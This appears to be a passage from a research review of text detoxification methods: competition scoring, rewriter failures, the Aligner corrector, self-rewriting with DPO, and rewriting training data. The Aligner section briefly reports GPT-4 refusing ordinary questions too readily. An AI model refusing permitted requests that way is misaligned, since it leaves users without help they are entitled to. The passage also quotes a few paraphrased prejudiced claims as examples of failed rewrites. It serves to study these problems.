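Each rewrite received three scores between 0 and 1, which Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, set out in detail. The non-toxicity score combines a classifier's estimate that the rewrite is harmless with a comparison to human rewrites. The fluency score comes from a model that closely matches human judgements of fluency. For similarity, another model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score compares these lists:

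similarity = 0.4 × similarity to the original + 0.6 × similarity to the human rewrite

The joint score for a sentence is the product of all three:

joint score = non-toxicity × similarity × fluency

Suppose a rewrite of the customer's complaint scores 0.95 for non-toxicity and 0.9 for both similarity and fluency, giving a joint score of about 0.77. Replacing the complaint with "Please be kind" might score 1 for non-toxicity and fluency but only 0.2 for similarity, for a joint score of 0.2. The scoring rightly penalises a system that discards the complaint. It would also penalise one that discarded a prejudiced claim, unless the human rewrite had dropped the claim too.

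A system can get much of the available score by removing rude words. Dang and D'Elia's system had the best average, 0.685, on the nine languages with human-written training examples. A baseline that only deleted words on a list of toxic terms averaged 0.536 and beat their system in Amharic and Tatar.

The competition also excluded the cases that would most test a rewriter's understanding. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024) limited the previous year's task to explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or rude words in a sentence that also has neutral content. It left out implicit toxicity, such as sarcasm and passive aggression, and Dang and D'Elia confirm that the 2025 competition did the same. "Someone his age would be happier in a job without computers" would fall outside the task because it contains no rude word.

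Even explicitly toxic sentences may have no harmless content to keep. For the French data, Dementieva and colleagues had a language model reject sentences that nobody could detoxify without drastically changing them. It rejected about half of the most toxic sentences, compared with 22% of the milder ones. The Japanese annotator considered 3,488 sentences, rewrote 600 and skipped the rest, mostly because they were toxic throughout. The results therefore come from sentences that suit rewriting unusually well.

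### What survives in the rewritten text

The errors of one competing system show how a message can stay hostile after its swear words are removed. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that marked the toxic words in each sentence, had a model rewrite the sentence, and sent the result back for another attempt if a classifier still found it toxic. In English, the system scored 0.922 for non-toxicity and 0.604 for similarity.

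The system handled plain insults well, changing "You're an idiot" to "You're wrong". But it changed "worthless scum like you" to "People like you can't keep vandalizing it", which has no abusive words but is still confrontational. In another case, it replaced a slang word in a sexual demand with the standard term and left the demand intact. Lai-Lopez and colleagues also report that it tended to miss sarcasm and subtle stereotypes. Extra attempts sometimes made the rewrites worse, producing "Please be kind" regardless of what the original said.

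These examples don't show how often each error occurs. The researchers read only 20 outputs for each language other than English, and they read those in machine translation. Dang and D'Elia found a similar problem in French and Italian, where their own system replaced obscene insults with words for "idiots" and "losers".

Disguised insults are harder to correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, asked 17 models to remove the toxic language from 1,556 Chinese texts but keep the writer's anger or frustration. Some texts disguised the insult by replacing words with emoji or homophones (words that sound the same). The table shows how often a classifier judged the rewrites non-toxic.

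| Model | Ordinary sentences | Emoji | Homophones | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 75.5% | 82.1% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9% | 77.6% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 90.5% | 36.7% | 46.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9% | 32.7% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The drop is large, but the last three columns are based on only about 49, 39 and 34 texts. These models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

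The models usually removed the toxic words even when the rewrite failed. In the emoji texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed 86% of the words annotators had marked as toxic, but only a third of its rewrites passed. Some hostility may have remained in the rest of the sentence. The classifier may also have misclassified permitted anger as toxic, which is how Wang and colleagues explain similar failures by reasoning models.

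Wang and colleagues had good reason to keep the anger. In 100 comparisons, annotators chose which version better preserved the writer's intent. They picked the one that kept the writer's tone 79 times and an overly polite one 21 times. The wording of the question favoured this result. Still, a shop that receives a politely worded complaint may not realise how unhappy the customer is. The researchers removed hate speech and attacks on identity from their data, so the study covers rudeness much better than prejudice.

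### A small model that corrects a larger one

When a model wrote the text, a rewriter may need to correct bad advice as well as bad language. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an influential early attempt at this in *Aligner*. They collected answers from several open models to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, a Llama 2 model and human annotators then revised the answers that fell short of principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The researchers trained a small model, Aligner, first to copy answers unchanged and then to turn the original answers into the revised ones. Aligner could then correct answers from other models without access to their weights.

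The probability of a final answer now depends on both models:

P(final answer | question) = Σ P_Aligner(final answer | question, draft) × P_model(draft | question), summed over all possible drafts

Aligner changes what the user receives but leaves P_model unchanged. Suppose the hiring assistant ranks applicants unfairly in 80% of its drafts, and a corrector fixes 90% of those and leaves fair drafts alone. Then 8% of the final rankings are unfair, though the assistant is as biased as before. That is a real improvement for applicants, not a surface correction, as long as the company acts on the corrected rankings.

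It is less clear whether Aligner corrects substance as well as tone. Ji and colleagues tested it on 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading systems. The table shows the improvements they report for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Quality tested | Average of 11 models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 82.5% | 27.7% |
| Reasoning about dialogues | 55.2% | 6.2% |
| Harmlessness, on two tests | 21.2% and 26.4% | 25.8% and 28.0% |
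| Truthfulness | 4.0% | −1.2% |

The pattern suggests that a small corrector can make an answer kinder more easily than it can make it true, though the comparison is rough because each row comes from a different test. The 68.9% improvement in helpfulness given in the abstract matches the average of the empathy and reasoning results. On the two safety tests, helpfulness improved by only 21.9%.

Some of the corrections changed more than tone. Where GPT-4 had refused too readily, Aligner added information that made the answer useful. But the scores don't show how often a corrected answer reached a different conclusion from the draft. A researcher could measure this for the hiring assistant by counting how often the corrected ranking differs from the original.

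A successor to Aligner, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones. The larger model then continues from the corrected text, so an early correction can change the substance of everything that follows, whereas Aligner has to repair the whole answer by itself. Stream Aligner is meant to draw more correct knowledge out of the larger model and rely less on the small one. This could plausibly change more than tone, but a direct test would again have to compare conclusions.

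### Training a model on its rewritten text

Ji and colleagues also propose training the larger model on the corrected answers, which could change its disposition. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) tested this kind of training on toxic language. Its method needs no second model, because each model detects and rewrites its own toxic text.

The model first writes freely and flags expressions in its own output as toxic. The most frequent ones, such as "lazy" and "stupid", form a list. When the model later uses a listed expression, it checks whether the text so far is toxic. If so, it rewrites the text and continues from the new version. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with DPO to prefer the rewritten text to the original.

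The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written, often prejudiced statements about social groups. The table shows how much of each model's text an automated scorer rated as toxic.

| Model | Own text before training | Own text after training | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 20.0% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 21.5% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 8.0% | 0.00% |
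| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 13.7% | 0.02% |

By this measure, rewriting outputs was far more thorough than training. The comparison isn't exact, because the rewritten text came from the training prompts and the other figures came from separate test prompts. But training made the models themselves write less toxic text, which an external rewriter can't do. A company could use both, training the model to produce fewer toxic drafts and rewriting to correct those that remain.

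The improvement carried over only weakly to different prompts. On text from another detoxification dataset, the toxic share of Llama 3.2 3B's output fell from 9.2% to 7.3%, a reduction of about a fifth, compared with about three-quarters on ToxiGen.

Training may also have slightly improved the model's judgement. On a set of tweets containing implicit hate speech, Llama 3.2 3B's classification accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%. Its AUC rose only from 0.689 to 0.709, so most of the gain in accuracy probably came from a change in how readily the model labelled tweets hateful, not from getting better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

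The toxicity scores can't show whether the rewritten text still expresses a prejudice. The rewriting instructions were to avoid stereotypes but also to preserve the core meaning. One example in the instructions turns "These students are lazy and don't want to work" into a sentence saying that the students "may benefit from additional motivation and support", which still implies that they lack motivation. Another changes a statement that an idea is dumb and won't work into a suggestion that it might need refinement, which is a different assessment. A model trained on such pairs could learn to be kinder, vaguer, or more polite in expressing the same low opinion.

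### Rewriting the training data

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Detoxification for LLM* to rewrite toxic documents before a model learns from them. If developers did this before pretraining, they would be correcting the model early, even though people had already written the documents.

Their method asks a language model to rewrite each text. A smaller model, which they had trained on hate speech, runs alongside it. Where the small model favours a word more strongly than the rewriter does, the software can lower that word's score. This resembles the use of a bad medical adviser in SingProbe-Med. The software produces several versions and keeps the one with the highest value of

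0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

This rule can favour a version that keeps a prejudiced claim. If that version has a toxicity of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.90, it scores 0.90. A version that drops the claim might have a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.60, and score only 0.79.

Shao and colleagues tested the method only on models that had already finished pretraining, which they fine-tuned on 640 rewritten texts. They then had each model continue each test prompt 25 times and measured how often at least one continuation was toxic.

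| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 16% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 16% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 13% |

The abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting figure as 42%, but that is the result of the best competing method. The effect also extended to prompts about disability, a subject the researchers had left out of the rewritten texts. On these prompts, GPT2-XL's rate fell from 40% to 19%.

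Shao and colleagues argue that late methods can't fully suppress what a model has learned from toxic data. Yet their own correction was late, and by their measure it worked well with only 640 texts. This result shows that such data can change a finished model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that rewriting a corpus before pretraining would work better. They also didn't compare their method with fine-tuning on ordinary inoffensive text, which might have had some of the same effect.

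The fine-tuned models wrote less varied text. For GPT2-XL, the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22. This may explain part of the improvement, because 25 similar continuations give a model fewer chances to produce a toxic one. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by about one percentage point for GPT2-XL and OPT-6.7B, two for LLaMA2-7B and four for Falcon-7B.

These percentages can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' because they counted toxic responses one by one. Both studies show that training on rewritten text changes what a model tends to write, at least on prompts like those tested. Neither study examined the models' internal states, so it's unclear whether the training weakened the toxic tendency or only bypassed it, as DPO appeared to bypass some neurons in GPT-2.

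The published examples from the rewritten corpus show why a low toxicity score is not enough. In one, the rewriter replaced a slur for Jews with the ordinary word but kept the claim that they have taken control. That text could teach a model an antisemitic conspiracy theory in language that a toxicity classifier is less likely to flag. In another example, the rewriter reversed the meaning of an obscene complaint about foreigners by turning it into a statement that they "just don't bother me".

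Some of the fine-tuned models' own continuations have the same fault. When Shao and colleagues prompted LLaMA2-7B with a prejudiced statement about women who have relationships with trans women, one continuation added "that's how I see it". The added words are inoffensive, but they endorse the statement. To find out whether training on rewritten text reduced a prejudice, researchers would have to measure which claims the model accepts and how it treats the people concerned, as Hofmann and colleagues did with their hypothetical trials.
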